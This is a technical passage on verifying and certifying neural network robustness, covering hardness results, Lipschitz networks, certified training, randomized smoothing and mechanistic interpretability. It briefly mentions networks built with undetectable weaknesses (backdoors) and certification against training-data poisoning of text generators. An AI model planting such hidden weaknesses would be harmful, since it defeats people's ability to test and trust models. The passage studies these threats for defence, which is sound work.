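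With templates at fixed layers, verification ranged from 1.9 times faster to 14% slower than without them. It slowed down when few regions fitted the template, because the time spent on lookups was then wasted. Das and colleagues trace the variation largely to unstable ReLUs. A ReLU that is unstable in any region the template covers must also be unstable in the template. When different ReLUs are unstable in different regions, a template wide enough to cover all the regions becomes too loose to prove anything. Proof reuse generally worked better on networks trained for certification than on ordinary ones.

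Their own program, FastCert, tries 200 sample regions first and uses templates only where they are likely to help. It was 1.13 times faster on average than the fixed approach. The amount of work templates can save is also limited. In a nine-layer network with templates after layer 2, every region still has to pass through the first two layers, so the work can shrink by a factor of 4.5 at most.

### The hardness argument

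Trees are only one format for a certificate, and a cleverer format might be shorter. An argument from complexity theory applies to every format that a computer can check:

1. Finding an input that violates a specification is NP-complete for ReLU networks.
2. Certifying that no such input exists is therefore coNP-complete.
3. If every network that meets its specification had a short certificate, NP would equal coNP.
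4. NP does not equal coNP.

It follows that some networks meet their specifications and have no short certificate.

**NP-completeness.** A problem is in NP if every "yes" answer has short evidence that a computer can check quickly. It is NP-complete if, in addition, every other problem in NP translates into it. Katz and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, argued that finding a violating input is NP-complete by translating a logic puzzle called 3-SAT into a network. The puzzle is a list of clauses such as "a or b or not c", and the task is to make every clause true by choosing which letters are true. Let 1 stand for true and 0 for false. A network can compute "not x" as 1 − x, and "x₁ or x₂ or x₃" as

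1 − ReLU(1 − x₁ − x₂ − x₃)

which is 0 if all three are 0, and 1 if any of them is 1. The last layer adds up the clauses. Some choice of zeros and ones makes the total equal the number of clauses exactly when the puzzle has a solution.

Sälzer and Lange (2022), in *Reachability In Simple Neural Networks*, found two gaps in the original proof. A network's inputs can be fractions, and three inputs of ⅓ also give a clause the value 1, although none of them is true. The original translation did not fully exclude such inputs. The proof also took for granted that some violating input has few enough digits to serve as short evidence. Sälzer and Lange closed both gaps, the second by using the on-off pattern of the ReLUs as the evidence instead of the input. Once the pattern is fixed, only linear constraints remain, which a computer can solve in polynomial time. They also showed that the problem stays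 just as hard for networks with one hidden layer and one output.

**From NP to coNP.** A certificate has to establish that no violating input exists. The question "Does this network meet its specification?" is in coNP, the class of problems whose "no" answers have short evidence, because a violating input is short evidence for "no". Every other problem in coNP can be translated into this one. If its "yes" answers always had short evidence too, then so would the "yes" answers to every problem in coNP, and NP would equal coNP.

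**The open premise.** Complexity theorists generally expect NP and coNP to differ, but nobody has proved it. A proof would also show that P ≠ NP, where P is the class of problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time. That question was still open on December 3, 2026, when Lance Fortnow's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (Computational Complexity, 2026) ranked it as the biggest open problem in mathematics. Nine days earlier, *VP ≠ VNP* (Computational Complexity, 2026) had reported that Anthropic proved an algebraic counterpart, which concerns how many additions and multiplications it takes to compute certain polynomials. That result leaves both P versus NP and NP versus coNP open.

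The conclusion only describes how certificate length grows as networks get larger, so it cannot rule out a certificate short enough to be practical for any particular network. Even if a short certificate exists, though, it may be impossible to find in a reasonable time.

### Settling for a smaller distance

The safe distance of an input is the size of the smallest change that alters the network's answer. A user who wants a quick result might accept a proof that no change within a somewhat smaller distance alters the answer. Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018) proved in *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks* that even this is hard in the worst case when changes are measured by the ℓ1 norm, the total size of the changes to all the pixels. Unless P = NP, no polynomial-time method can guarantee that the distance it reports is within a factor of about ln n of the true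 one, where n is the number of neurons. For 10,000 neurons, ln n is about 9, so as a rough illustration, a network that is safe up to a distance of 9 might get a guarantee of only 1.

Weng and colleagues also derived a stronger statement about running time from the exponential time hypothesis, which holds that solving 3-SAT requires exponential time. Anthropic's *A 2ᵒ⁽ⁿ⁾ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) refutes that hypothesis with a computer-checked proof, and OpenAI had announced its own refutation the day before. The ln n result still stands because it does not depend on the hypothesis. OpenAI's algorithm, at least, does not make verification faster in practice. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculates that it amounts to trying every possibility on any 3-SAT problem with fewer than 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses, which is more than any computer could store.

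Results on actual networks were much better than the worst case the theorem allows. On small networks, Weng and colleagues' fast bounds were within a factor of two or three of the exact distance, and their program was more than 10,000 times faster than *Reluplex*, which computes that distance exactly.

### Do trained networks belong to the hard cases?

The hardness theorems cover all networks, including ones built to encode logic puzzles. Training produces a small and unusual selection of networks, which may be much easier to certify. Fortnow makes the same point in Computational Complexity about P ≠ NP, which could be true even if existing programs work well on the problems people care about. The high success rates in the verification competition give this objection some support, although designers had simplified some of the networks.

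Sälzer and Lange write that practical networks easily meet the conditions under which the problem is hard. These conditions concern the number of layers and the range of weights. An ordinary-looking architecture can therefore contain a hard case, but this doesn't establish how often training produces one.

Sälzer and Lange also identify an easy case, in which the number of ReLUs stays below a fixed limit. Verification then takes polynomial time, because the number of on-off patterns is limited as well. The same reasoning works for a large network in which only k ReLUs are unstable, since a proof then needs at most 2ᵏ leaves. With ten unstable ReLUs, that is at most 1,024 leaves, however many stable ReLUs the network has. VGGNet16 is probably such a case when only a few pixels change slightly. How easy a trained network is to verify depends a good deal on how many of its ReLUs are unstable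 under the threat model.

Another reply to the objection comes from cryptography. Under its standard assumptions, someone can build a network that performs normally but has a weakness no efficient test can detect. Good performance on ordinary data is therefore no evidence that a network from an untrusted source is one of the easy cases.

### Short programs with long proofs

A compact description of what a network computes does not guarantee a compact certificate. SHA-256 is a hash function, a program that turns any file into a string of 256 bits that looks random. Its code is about a hundred lines long, and programmers know exactly what every step does. One could implement it as a ReLU network using building blocks like the ones for 3-SAT.

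If we choose a 256-bit string at random, almost certainly no 128-bit input produces it, because there are only 2¹²⁸ inputs and 2²⁵⁶ possible strings. But for a particular string, nobody knows a proof much shorter than trying all 2¹²⁸ inputs. Programmers understand each step of the function, but that doesn't help, because the function scrambles its input so thoroughly that ruling out one input gives no information about the next. In the two-input network, by contrast, the formula x₁ + max(x₁, x₂) let us rule out every violation at once.

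Nobody has proved that SHA-256 lacks short proofs of this kind, and someone may still find structure in it. In *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets*, Basu and Sabin (2026) report speculation that AI companies are holding back results in cryptography, though AI has not publicly broken any widely used encryption.

### From one input to all inputs

Most certificates cover the surroundings of one input. Gokavarapu treats certificates for separate regions as parts of a global proof, but that proof is complete only if the regions together cover every input. The number of regions needed depends heavily on how many numbers make up an input. Suppose each number runs from 0 to 1 and each certificate allows changes of 0.1 in either direction, and so covers a box 0.2 wide. An input to ACAS Xu has five numbers, so 5⁵ = 3,125 boxes fill the whole space. A picture of a digit with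 784 pixels requires 5⁷⁸⁴ boxes, or about 10⁵⁴⁸. Certificates for 10,000 test pictures would leave practically all of the space uncovered.

Most of the space is noise, and users care only about pictures that could be digits. But nobody can show that a collection of boxes covers those pictures without a mathematical definition of the set. For local robustness, full coverage is impossible because some boxes would contain images from two classes, as in the steps from dog to cat described earlier.

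Certificates for a random sample do support a statistical estimate. If 9,000 out of 10,000 randomly chosen digits have certificates, a verifier could probably certify about 90% of new digits from the same source. To find out whether a particular new digit is among them, someone has to run the verifier on that digit. The templates that Das and colleagues studied do not remove this step, because each template comes from a single picture. The estimate also assumes that new digits arrive at random, but an attacker can pick one from the remaining 10%.

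## Networks built to be easy to certify

The verifiers described so far search for a proof about a finished network. The search often fails because the network wasn't designed to make a proof easy. Developers can avoid much of this work by building the network differently. They can limit how fast its output changes as the input changes, train it on a verifier's bounds, or replace its answer with a majority vote over its answers to many noisy copies of the input. None of these methods requires understanding what the network has learned, but all three reduce accuracy and cover only small changes to the input.

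### Limiting how fast the output changes

A function is L-Lipschitz if its output never moves more than L times as far as its input. Suppose this holds for a classifier's list of scores, with both distances in Euclidean length. When the input moves by a distance r, the list of scores moves by at most L × r. The margin, which is the top score minus the runner-up's, shrinks fastest if the top score falls and the runner-up rises by equal amounts. Each then changes by L × r/√2, so the margin shrinks by at most √2 × L × r. The answer therefore stays the same within

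certified radius = margin ÷ (√2 × L)

A margin of 0.5 with L = 1 gives a radius of 0.35. Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) point out in *Lipschitz Thinking* that this takes little computation. A single run of the network gives the margin, and the same L applies to every input, so a new picture does not require a new proof search.

Most ordinary networks are also L-Lipschitz for some L, but the smallest valid L is hard to find. Multiplying the limits for the separate layers gives a quick upper bound. A ReLU never increases distances, and a weight matrix stretches them by at most its largest singular value. A network from the section on local robustness shows how much this bound can lose:

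y = 1 − ReLU(x₁ − x₂) − ReLU(x₂ − x₁)

The first layer stretches distances by at most 2 and the second by at most √2, so multiplying the two bounds gives an L of about 2.8. At the input (0.5, 0.5), y is 1. Since y is already the difference between two scores, the certified radius is y ÷ L, or 0.35. The smallest valid L is √2, which gives a radius of 0.71, the distance at which y reaches zero. Each further layer can reduce the certified radius again in the same way.

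A large margin is evidence of robustness only if L is small. An ordinary 56-layer network had a margin of 10.2 on one small photograph, but Brau and colleagues show that the margin fell to zero within a distance of about 0.07 from the photograph. A network with L = 1 had a certified radius of 0.24 around the same photograph.

Developers get a small L by making every layer 1-Lipschitz, so that the product is 1. They usually do this with orthogonal matrices, which rotate or reflect vectors without changing their length. One technique adds a penalty to training that pulls each matrix toward orthogonality, though the matrix may end up only approximately orthogonal. Another computes each matrix from unrestricted numbers with a formula that always gives an orthogonal result. For example, the matrix exponential of θ − θᵀ is orthogonal for any square matrix θ. If θ is 2 × 2, the result is a rotation,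 and training adjusts the angle. A third technique updates the weights in steps that always lead from one orthogonal matrix to another.

Training must also enlarge the margins, because a 1-Lipschitz network with tiny margins has certificates that are valid but cover radii too small to be useful. A typical loss penalizes every training picture whose margin is below √2 × L × ε, where ε is the radius the developers want to certify.

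*LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) describes a network of this kind with two billion parameters, about 15 times as many as VGGNet16. Nearly all the parameters are in 64 square matrices. The network's other operations, such as taking absolute values, cannot increase distances, so a checker has to confirm once that none of the matrices stretches any vector, and then run the network once for each picture. A large network can therefore have a compact certificate even though nobody knows what its units detect.

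The restriction on L makes the network much less accurate. On ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, it classifies 41.0% of unaltered test pictures correctly. Its certified accuracy, the share of pictures it classifies correctly with a proof of stability, is 22.4% at a radius of 1. A version trained for a radius of 36/255, or about 0.14, classifies 57.0% of unaltered pictures correctly and has a certified accuracy of 41.2%. In tests on 400 of the classes, quadrupling the width from 1,024 to 4,096 raised certified accuracy from 22.9% to 30.0%, while quadrupling the depth from 32 to 128 layers added less than one point.

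Attention, which makes transformers hard to verify, also does not fit this method, because its rate of change, like the slope of x², grows without limit as the inputs grow. Researchers have proposed substitutes whose rate of change has a fixed limit, but Brau and colleagues know of no transformer certified at radii comparable to those of other image networks. Hu and colleagues' network leaves out attention and instead passes information between neighboring parts of a picture by shifting some of the numbers one position, which leaves distances unchanged.

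The guarantee also depends on computing L correctly. A common routine for finding the largest singular value approaches it from below, so stopping early gives an L that is too small and a certified radius that is too large. Brau and colleagues report that Tobler's group found exploitable flaws in the reference code for GloRo, a method of this type. In one demonstration, the code certified 98.42% of a set of test digits at a radius of 1.58, but attacks within that radius succeeded on a large share of them.

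### Training on a verifier's bounds

Training reduces a loss, a number that is high when the right answer gets a low score. With two classes, the usual loss is log(1 + e^(−margin)), where the margin is the right answer's score minus the other one. To make a network robust, developers would like to minimize the loss under the worst permitted change to each picture. Finding that change is as hard as verification, but they can approximate its loss from below or above. Adversarial training runs an attack and uses the loss on the altered picture, which can't exceed the worst-case loss. Certified training computes the loss from a verifier's lower bound on the margin, so the result is at least as high as the worst-case loss.

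Suppose the margin is 2 on the original picture and 1 on the most harmful alteration that an attack finds, while interval bounds show only that it never falls below −1. The losses are 0.13, 0.31 and 1.31, and the worst-case loss lies somewhere between 0.31 and 1.31. Most recent methods combine attacks with interval bounds, and one of the simplest takes a weighted average:

training loss = α × 1.31 + (1 − α) × 0.31

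This average may be lower than the worst-case loss. That does not undermine the certificates, because a verifier proves them separately after training.

In *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026) tried values of α from 0.05 down to 0.0005 on TinyImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet. As α fell, accuracy on unaltered pictures rose. Certified accuracy also rose at first, but then dropped sharply as the interval bounds lost their influence on training.

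Training with linear relaxation usually produces worse networks than training with intervals, even though its bounds are tighter. Melis and colleagues cite two explanations. One, from Jovanović's group, is that tighter relaxations make the loss discontinuous and hard to minimize. For example, some versions of linear relaxation bound a ReLU from below by a line of slope 0 or slope 1, whichever fits better. A tiny change in a weight can switch the line and make the bound jump. Interval bounds change continuously with the weights, which suits the gradual adjustments of training.

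The other explanation, from Mao's group, is that training on interval bounds favors networks for which those bounds are tight. In a network with no negative weights, for example, the lowest inputs always give the lowest output, and interval bounds are exact. Training with a tighter relaxation puts less pressure on the weights to make interval bounds tight. Interval training also rules out many arrangements of weights that would classify pictures well.

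CIFAR-10, a set of small color photographs in ten classes, is the usual test. For changes of up to 2/255 in each color value, training with intervals alone gave 56.0% certified accuracy and 67.5% accuracy on unaltered pictures. Melis and colleagues raised these figures to 65.1% and 79.2% by adding guidance from a second network trained against attacks. At 8/255, their method raised certified accuracy only slightly, from 35.3% with intervals alone to 35.8%.

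*Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* confirms that progress at larger changes has stalled. It also finds that researchers commonly tune their training settings on the test pictures. In its experiments, tuning on separate pictures gave consistently worse results, so published accuracies are probably somewhat too high.

### Voting over noisy copies

Randomized smoothing leaves the network alone and changes how people use it. A program makes many copies of the input, adds independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every number in each copy, and runs the network on all of them. The most common answer becomes the prediction. Let pA be the probability that a noisy copy gets the winning class and pB the probability for the runner-up. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter showed in 2019 that the winner cannot change within a Euclidean distance of

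(σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB))

Φ(t) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below t, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. For example, 99% of the curve lies below 2.33, so Φ⁻¹(0.99) is 2.33 and Φ⁻¹(0.01) is −2.33. With σ = 0.5, pA = 0.99 and pB = 0.01, the radius is 0.25 × 4.65, or 1.16.

The formula holds because a small change to the input moves the cloud of noisy copies only slightly, so the old and new clouds overlap. In the worst case, the attacker moves the cloud directly away from the region where the winning class gets its votes. A move of length r then lowers pA from Φ(2.33) to Φ(2.33 − r/σ) and raises pB from Φ(−2.33) to Φ(−2.33 + r/σ). At r = 1.16 both reach 50%, and at any shorter distance the winning class still has more votes. Brau and colleagues describe smoothing as another way of limiting the Lipschitz constant, because Φ⁻¹(pA) changes by at most 1/σ per unit of distance, whatever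 network produced the votes.

The network can therefore be of any size or kind, and no one has to inspect its weights. But the guarantee applies only to the vote. Without the noise, the original network may be as easy to fool as before.

The guarantee is also statistical, because nobody can compute pA exactly. If all of 10,000 noisy copies get the same answer, pA is at least 0.9993 with 99.9% confidence, which gives a radius of 1.6 when σ is 0.5. If all of 100,000 copies get the same answer, the radius increases to only 1.9. Hu and colleagues note that smoothing takes thousands to tens of thousands of runs per picture, and that researchers have mostly tested it on 1,000 pictures or fewer. *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (2025) used 250 pictures.

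More noise extends the radius but hides the details that the network needs. Many systems therefore pass each copy through a diffusion model, a network trained to remove noise, before classifying it. Carlini and colleagues used this arrangement in 2022 to certify 71% of ImageNet pictures at a radius of 0.5, far more than Lipschitz networks certify. *Certified Robustness from Approximate Gaussian Mixture Structures in Pretrained Latent Spaces* (2026) presents a method that is 9 to 12 times faster, but systems with diffusion models still lead in its ImageNet comparison. *SPLITZ* (2024) combines smoothing with a Lipschitz limit and reached 43.2% on CIFAR-10 at a radius of 1.

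### The limit for per-pixel changes

Smoothing works much less well when an attacker can change every pixel slightly. If a picture has d numbers and each changes by ε, the Euclidean length of the change is ε√d. A Euclidean radius of R therefore guarantees safety only against changes of up to R/√d per number.

A CIFAR-10 picture has 3,072 numbers, so the radius of 1.16 covers changes of about 5/255 in each. An ImageNet picture has 150,528 numbers, so the same radius covers changes of only up to 0.8/255 in each, less than one step on the usual 256-level brightness scale. Certifying 8/255 on such a picture requires a radius of 12. If pA is 0.99, σ must then be about 5, which is five times the full range from black to white, and no picture would be recognizable under that much noise.

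Blum, Dick and colleagues proved in 2020 that noise of any kind must grow in proportion to ε√d to protect every possible classifier against changes of ε per input number. The theorem does not rule out methods that use knowledge of the network, such as certified training.

The same conversion applies to Lipschitz networks that use Euclidean distance. If every color value can change, the ImageNet certificates of Hu and colleagues at a radius of 1 guarantee safety only up to a change of 0.7/255 in each value.

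### What certificates cost in accuracy

*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compares the best ordinary networks with 186 networks trained to resist attacks. It uses empirical robust accuracy, the share of test pictures that a network still classifies correctly under the attacks tried so far, here a standard set of four. The table shows those figures beside the best certified accuracies from methods that don't rely on voting, with accuracies on unaltered pictures in parentheses.

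| Pictures and permitted change | Best ordinary network | Under attack | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 per color value | 99.5% | 75.3% (93.6%), best network | 40.4% (54.8%) |
| CIFAR-10, Euclidean distance | 99.5% | 76.4% (91.8%) at 0.5, average of 20 networks | 55.8% (92.7%) at 0.42 |
| ImageNet, 4/255 per color value | 91.0% | 46.7% (73.1%), average of 30 networks | – |
| ImageNet, Euclidean distance of 1 | 91.0% | – | 22.4% (41.0%) |

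SortNet, a network with a Lipschitz limit suited to per-pixel changes, achieved the 40.4%, and the other two certified results are from Hu and colleagues. ImageNet has no certified figure for 4/255 because the largest dataset in the standard tests of certified training is TinyImageNet. On TinyImageNet, Melis and colleagues certified 28.2% of pictures against changes of only 1/255.

On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the best certified accuracy is 35 points below the best accuracy under attack. Experiments by Melis and colleagues suggest that most of this gap would remain even if stronger attacks broke some of the pictures that count as robust today. They used a seven-layer network, much smaller than the one that reached 75.3%. When they trained it against attacks, it classified about 42% of pictures correctly under attack. With interval bounds in the training loss, the same design reached 36.7% under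 attack, and α,β-CROWN certified 35.8%. Less than one point remained undecided, so weak proofs explain very little of the gap. Training on intervals lowered accuracy under attack by about five points, and the rest of the gap comes from differences in size, design and training data.

Training at scale takes a lot of computation even without certificates. Brau and colleagues describe a network that reached 74% accuracy under attack after training on 300 million generated images, which took more than 10²¹ arithmetic operations. They also report that doubling the training data adds about five points of certified accuracy on CIFAR-10. Certified training has mostly used seven-layer networks, partly because interval bounds get looser with depth.

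These experiments also show that a network without certificates can resist attacks better than one that has them. At 2/255, the network that Melis and colleagues trained only against attacks classified 72.4% of pictures correctly under attack, but the verifier could not prove its answers for any of the first ten pictures, a small sample, in 1,000 seconds each. The network they trained for certification classified 68.4% correctly under attack, and nearly all of those answers were proved. Brau and colleagues add that a network can also be easy to certify without being robust, since a linear classifier is trivial to certify but easy to fool if its margins are small.

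### Certificates for language models

The attention steps in a language model rule out a simple Lipschitz bound, so researchers often use smoothing, which does not depend on the model's internals. *CluCERT* (2025) certifies models that assign a label to a text, such as "positive" for a film review. It guarantees that the label stays the same if an attacker replaces up to d tokens.

Other certificates cover insertions and deletions. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) uses a method that deletes tokens at random and takes a vote over the shortened texts. Suppose the program deletes each token with probability 0.9, and the model labels 95% of the shortened copies of a review "positive". If an attacker inserts six tokens, all six disappear from a copy with probability 0.9⁶, or 53%, leaving it exactly as it would have been without the attack. At least 0.53 × 0.95, or just over 50%,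 of the votes are then still "positive". With seven insertions, this argument no longer guarantees a majority. The high deletion rate also means that the model must classify a 200-word review from about 20 words at a time.

Lipschitz limits and interval bounds can also be used for text. Brau and colleagues describe a classifier with a Lipschitz limit for edit distance, so one run certifies its prediction against a certain number of edits. *Interval Bound Propagation over Unbounded Contexts* (2026) applies interval bounds to recurrent networks, which read a text one token at a time, and covers attacks that replace words with synonyms.

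All of these certificates cover only a tiny part of what people may type. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, a certificate that allows three replacements in a 20-token prompt covers about 10¹⁸ variants, but there are 10¹⁰⁰ possible prompts of that length. A paraphrase usually changes more than three tokens, so the guarantee usually doesn't cover it.

A certificate can also cover changes that should alter the label. Replacing "good" with "bad" in "the film was good" changes one token but reverses the sentiment, so a classifier certified to give both sentences the same label must be wrong about one of them. Small changes to a picture rarely cause this problem because they don't change what it shows.

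A guarantee about a label does not cover the replies a chatbot writes. *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (2026) certifies generated text, but against tampering with the training data rather than the prompt. Its method divides the training data among many models, which vote on each token of the reply. The guarantee for the first few tokens is only as strong as the guarantee for the weakest one. If the first three tokens can withstand 12, 9 and 3 changes to the training data, the three together can withstand only 3. Adding tokens may therefore weaken the guarantee but cannot strengthen it. All the models must also vote on each token before starting the next, which is too slow for a live conversation when the training data is split into 500 parts, as in the experiments.

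*Certified Mechanistic Edits* (2026) proves, for every sequence of tokens a model can receive, that a change to the model itself removes one skill and preserves others. The exact proofs work only on models made up of linear pieces, and the most complex of these models is a simplified transformer. For a standard transformer with softmax attention, the method has to use approximate bounds.

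## What it takes to explain what a network has learned

The networks certified so far have guarantees because their developers restricted them during training, or because a vote over noisy copies of the input replaces the network's own answer. An explanation of what a network has learned might offer another way to certify it. For the two-input network at the beginning, the formula x₁ + max(x₁, x₂) led directly to a proof. Researchers disagree about whether a similar explanation exists for a network with billions of weights.

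### Correspondence and compression

An explanation should match what the network does (correspondence) and be much shorter than the network (compression). Either is easy to achieve alone. A record of every multiplication and addition a network performs on every input corresponds perfectly, but for the handwritten 7 with its 26⁷⁸⁴ variants, reading the record would take as long as running the network on all of them. The statement "this network gets between 0% and 100% of digits right" is short and true, but it is equally true of a network with random weights.

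The formula for the two-input network does well on both counts, but only for inputs between 0 and 1. At x₁ = −1 and x₂ = 0, the network returns 0 and the formula gives −1. Correspondence therefore depends on which inputs the explanation is supposed to cover.

The pixel-scoring methods mentioned earlier produce saliency maps, each of which describes the network's behavior at only one input. The scores often measure how fast the output changes when one part of the input changes. In the two-input network at (0.5, 0.2), the output is 2x₁, so x₁ scores 2 and x₂ scores 0. At (0.2, 0.5), the output is x₁ + x₂, so both score 1. Each map is correct at its input, but neither shows that the network takes a maximum.

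Mechanistic interpretability aims to find the rule a network has learned. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) requires its explanations to be about the model, refer to real things inside it, trace causes, and be refutable by experiment.

### Features, circuits and superposition

The interpretability researcher Chris Olah compares a trained network to a compiled computer program whose variable names are gone, so that a reader has to work out what each memory location holds. In a network, the counterpart of a variable is a feature, which is a property of the input that the network represents. A feature is usually represented as a direction in a layer's activations (the numbers its units produce). A direction is a fixed pattern across the units, such as "unit 1 high and unit 2 half as high", and the feature is strong when a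 lot of that pattern is present. A circuit is a part of the network that carries out one task, for example by combining features for wheels and windows into a feature for cars.

Explaining what a network has learned is hard because a single unit, or neuron, can represent more than one feature. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. Researchers call such a neuron polysemantic.

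One proposed cause is superposition, the storing of more features than a layer has dimensions. Suppose a layer has only two numbers to hold three features:

A = (1, 0)
B = (−0.5, 0.87)
C = (−0.5, −0.87)

To read a feature, the next layer multiplies the two numbers by that feature's pair, adds the results and applies a ReLU. If only A is present, the reading for A is 1. The readings for B and C are −0.5, which the ReLU turns into 0, so the next layer recovers A exactly. If A and B are both present, the two numbers are 0.5 and 0.87, and the readings for A and B are only 0.5 each. If all three features are present, they cancel out and the information is lost. The scheme therefore works well only for features that rarely occur together.

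Neurons can also be polysemantic without superposition, as *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* points out. If a layer stores two features as the directions (0.7, 0.7) and (0.7, −0.7), its first neuron activates for both. But the directions are at right angles, so the features don't interfere, and the next layer can read each one perfectly.

### Separating overlapping features

A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller network that tries to recover the features from the activations. It approximates a layer's list of activations x as

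x ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …

where each d is a direction, each f is the strength of that feature on the current input, and b is a constant. A ReLU layer computes the strengths from x. Training reduces the error of the approximation plus a penalty on the total strength, so that only a few features are active at a time. With the three features above, most of the data would lie along three rays from the origin, and the autoencoder could find those rays.

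Bricken's group trained such autoencoders on the 512 neurons of a one-layer language model, using activations from 8 billion examples. They tried autoencoders with 512 to 131,072 features, studied a set of 4,096 features in detail, and argued that the typical feature was interpretable. They left open whether the model is really composed of these features or they are just a convenient description.

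A sparse autoencoder usually covers one layer. A crosscoder learns a single set of features that reconstructs several layers at once, so a feature that persists through ten layers appears once instead of ten times. Researchers also use crosscoders to compare two versions of a model.

Researchers can test correspondence by putting the reconstructed activations back into the model and measuring how much worse its predictions become. Bushnaq warns in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* that a small drop in performance may be weaker evidence of correspondence in a stronger model. If someone destroyed 95% of GPT-4's circuits, the other 5% might still get many of the most common predictions roughly right.

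Researchers can also find structure where none exists. In 2009 neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people, and standard statistics showed apparent brain activity that predicted the emotions in the pictures. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo et al., 2025) collects similar cases from AI. Saliency-type methods, sparse autoencoders and even some causal tests can produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights, which have learned nothing. The paper recommends testing every explanation against explicit alternatives.

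### Why a short explanation may not exist

In *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, Lillicrap and Kording (2019) argue that many networks may have no short explanation. They compare tic-tac-toe with Go. Tic-tac-toe has 255,168 possible games, but a player who follows three rules will never lose. For Go, nobody knows a compact way to judge a position. They estimate that Go has 10¹⁶⁰⁰ reasonably probable games, so a rule that excludes half of them leaves 5 × 10¹⁵⁹⁹. Any small set of rules leaves out a lot of information about how to play better, so a short book on Go can be correct and still omit most of what a strong program has learned.

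Lillicrap and Kording think image recognition is similar, because the world is full of facts that do not follow from one another. Balloons are made of rubber or foil, children and clowns often hold them, and a famous song has red ones. A network that recognizes as much as a person does must store a great many such facts, and a description that omits them describes a less capable network. When they wrote their paper, researchers could not readily compress networks trained on ImageNet below about 100,000 numbers, and nobody could interpret those numbers.

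The code that trains a network may be under 100 lines long, and people understand it. Lillicrap and Kording conclude that researchers understand how networks learn far better than what the networks have learned. The training code explains little of what a network has learned, because most of the information comes from the data and the only general way to find out what the code will produce is to run it.

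Physicists can summarize a gas by its temperature and pressure without tracking every atom, and some neuroscientists hope for a similar summary of the brain. Lillicrap and Kording doubt the comparison because a gas's atoms are interchangeable, while each cell in a brain may be unique. The same doubt applies to a trained network, whose units have different weights.

This argument is much stronger against explaining everything a network has learned than against certifying one property. The two-billion-parameter Lipschitz network has a compact certificate that contains no information about what it has learned. Even a certificate as long as the network would count as compact. The argument matters more when the specification depends on detailed knowledge. For example, a proof that a network never misclassifies a balloon as a traffic light would probably have to include some facts about how it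 recognizes balloons.

### The difficulty of finding the smallest explanation

Even where a short explanation exists, it may be hard to find. In 2020, Barceló and colleagues studied a simple kind of explanation, the smallest set of input values that settles a decision. If the set contains 40 pixels, the prediction stays the same however the others change. For a single weighted sum, a computer can find the smallest set quickly by first fixing the inputs whose change could do the most to overturn the decision. For a neural network, checking even one candidate set is a verification problem, and there may be exponentially many candidates. Barceló and colleagues proved that the combined problem is among the hardest in a class that complexity theorists expect to be larger than both NP and coNP.

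Bassan, Amir and Katz later compared this with finding a single set of inputs that determines the output on every picture. This global version turned out to be easier for neural networks, because a computer can check each pixel separately to see whether changing it would change the output on any picture. The smallest set consists of exactly the pixels that can change the output in this way. In an image classifier, that is likely to be nearly all of them, so the explanation is easier to find but hardly compresses anything.

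Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham found that many versions of searching for the smallest circuit are intractable too. These are worst-case results, like the hardness theorems for verification, and trained networks may be easier. Researchers can also settle for a circuit that isn't the smallest. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, show what can go wrong with an example in which ⊕ means "exactly one of the two is 1":

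output = x₂ ⊕ x₁ ⊕ x₁ ⊕ (x₁ ⊕ x₂) ⊕ (x₁ ⊕ x₂) ⊕ (x₂ ⊕ x₂)

Each of the six terms is one component. Equal terms cancel, so the output is always x₂. The first three components alone give the right output, and removing any one of them makes the output wrong. But removing both copies of x₁ from these three leaves x₂, which is correct. A program that tests one deletion at a time would therefore stop too early.

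In the same example, the second and fourth components, x₁ and x₁ ⊕ x₂, can also be combined to produce x₂, and both are needed. This circuit computes x₂ by canceling x₁, while the other copies it directly. Both circuits match the network on every input, so comparing outputs does not determine which algorithm is the right explanation.

### Circuits with proofs

Researchers usually test a circuit by fixing every other component at a constant, such as zero, and checking whether the circuit matches the network on some sample inputs. The two may stop matching when those inputs change slightly. Hadad and colleagues instead prove that they agree over a whole region of inputs. They feed the same input to the full network and to a copy containing only the circuit, then use α,β-CROWN to prove that the two sets of scores never differ by more than a chosen tolerance. A program goes through the components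 one by one and deletes each one if the proof still holds without it.

They tried this on image networks of the sizes used in the verification competition. The components were single neurons in the networks for digits and filters in the networks for other images. A filter detects the same pattern at every position in an image. They found 100 circuits in each network, one for each batch of images.

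| Pictures | Average size, found by sampling | Circuits that hold over the region | Average size, found with proofs | Average time with proofs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 16.5 | 46.5% | 19.2 | 2,971 s |
| Digits | 12.6 | 19.2% | 15.8 | 612 s |
| Traffic signs | 28.9 | 27.6% | 29.6 | 991 s |
| TaxiNet (aircraft taxiing) | 5.8 | 9.5% | 6.8 | 180 s |

All the circuits found with proofs hold over their regions, and they are only slightly larger than those found by sampling. Sampling took less than a third of a second per circuit, while the proofs required thousands of times more computation.

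Fixing the other components at zero is somewhat arbitrary, since they may never all be zero in normal use. Hadad and colleagues therefore ran a second test, in which those components could take any values they reach on inputs in the region. Depending on the network, between 33% and 63% of the circuits found by fixing the other components at zero or average values passed. When the two tests are combined and a technical condition holds, adding components can never break a circuit, so deleting them one at a time leaves a circuit from which no group can be removed.

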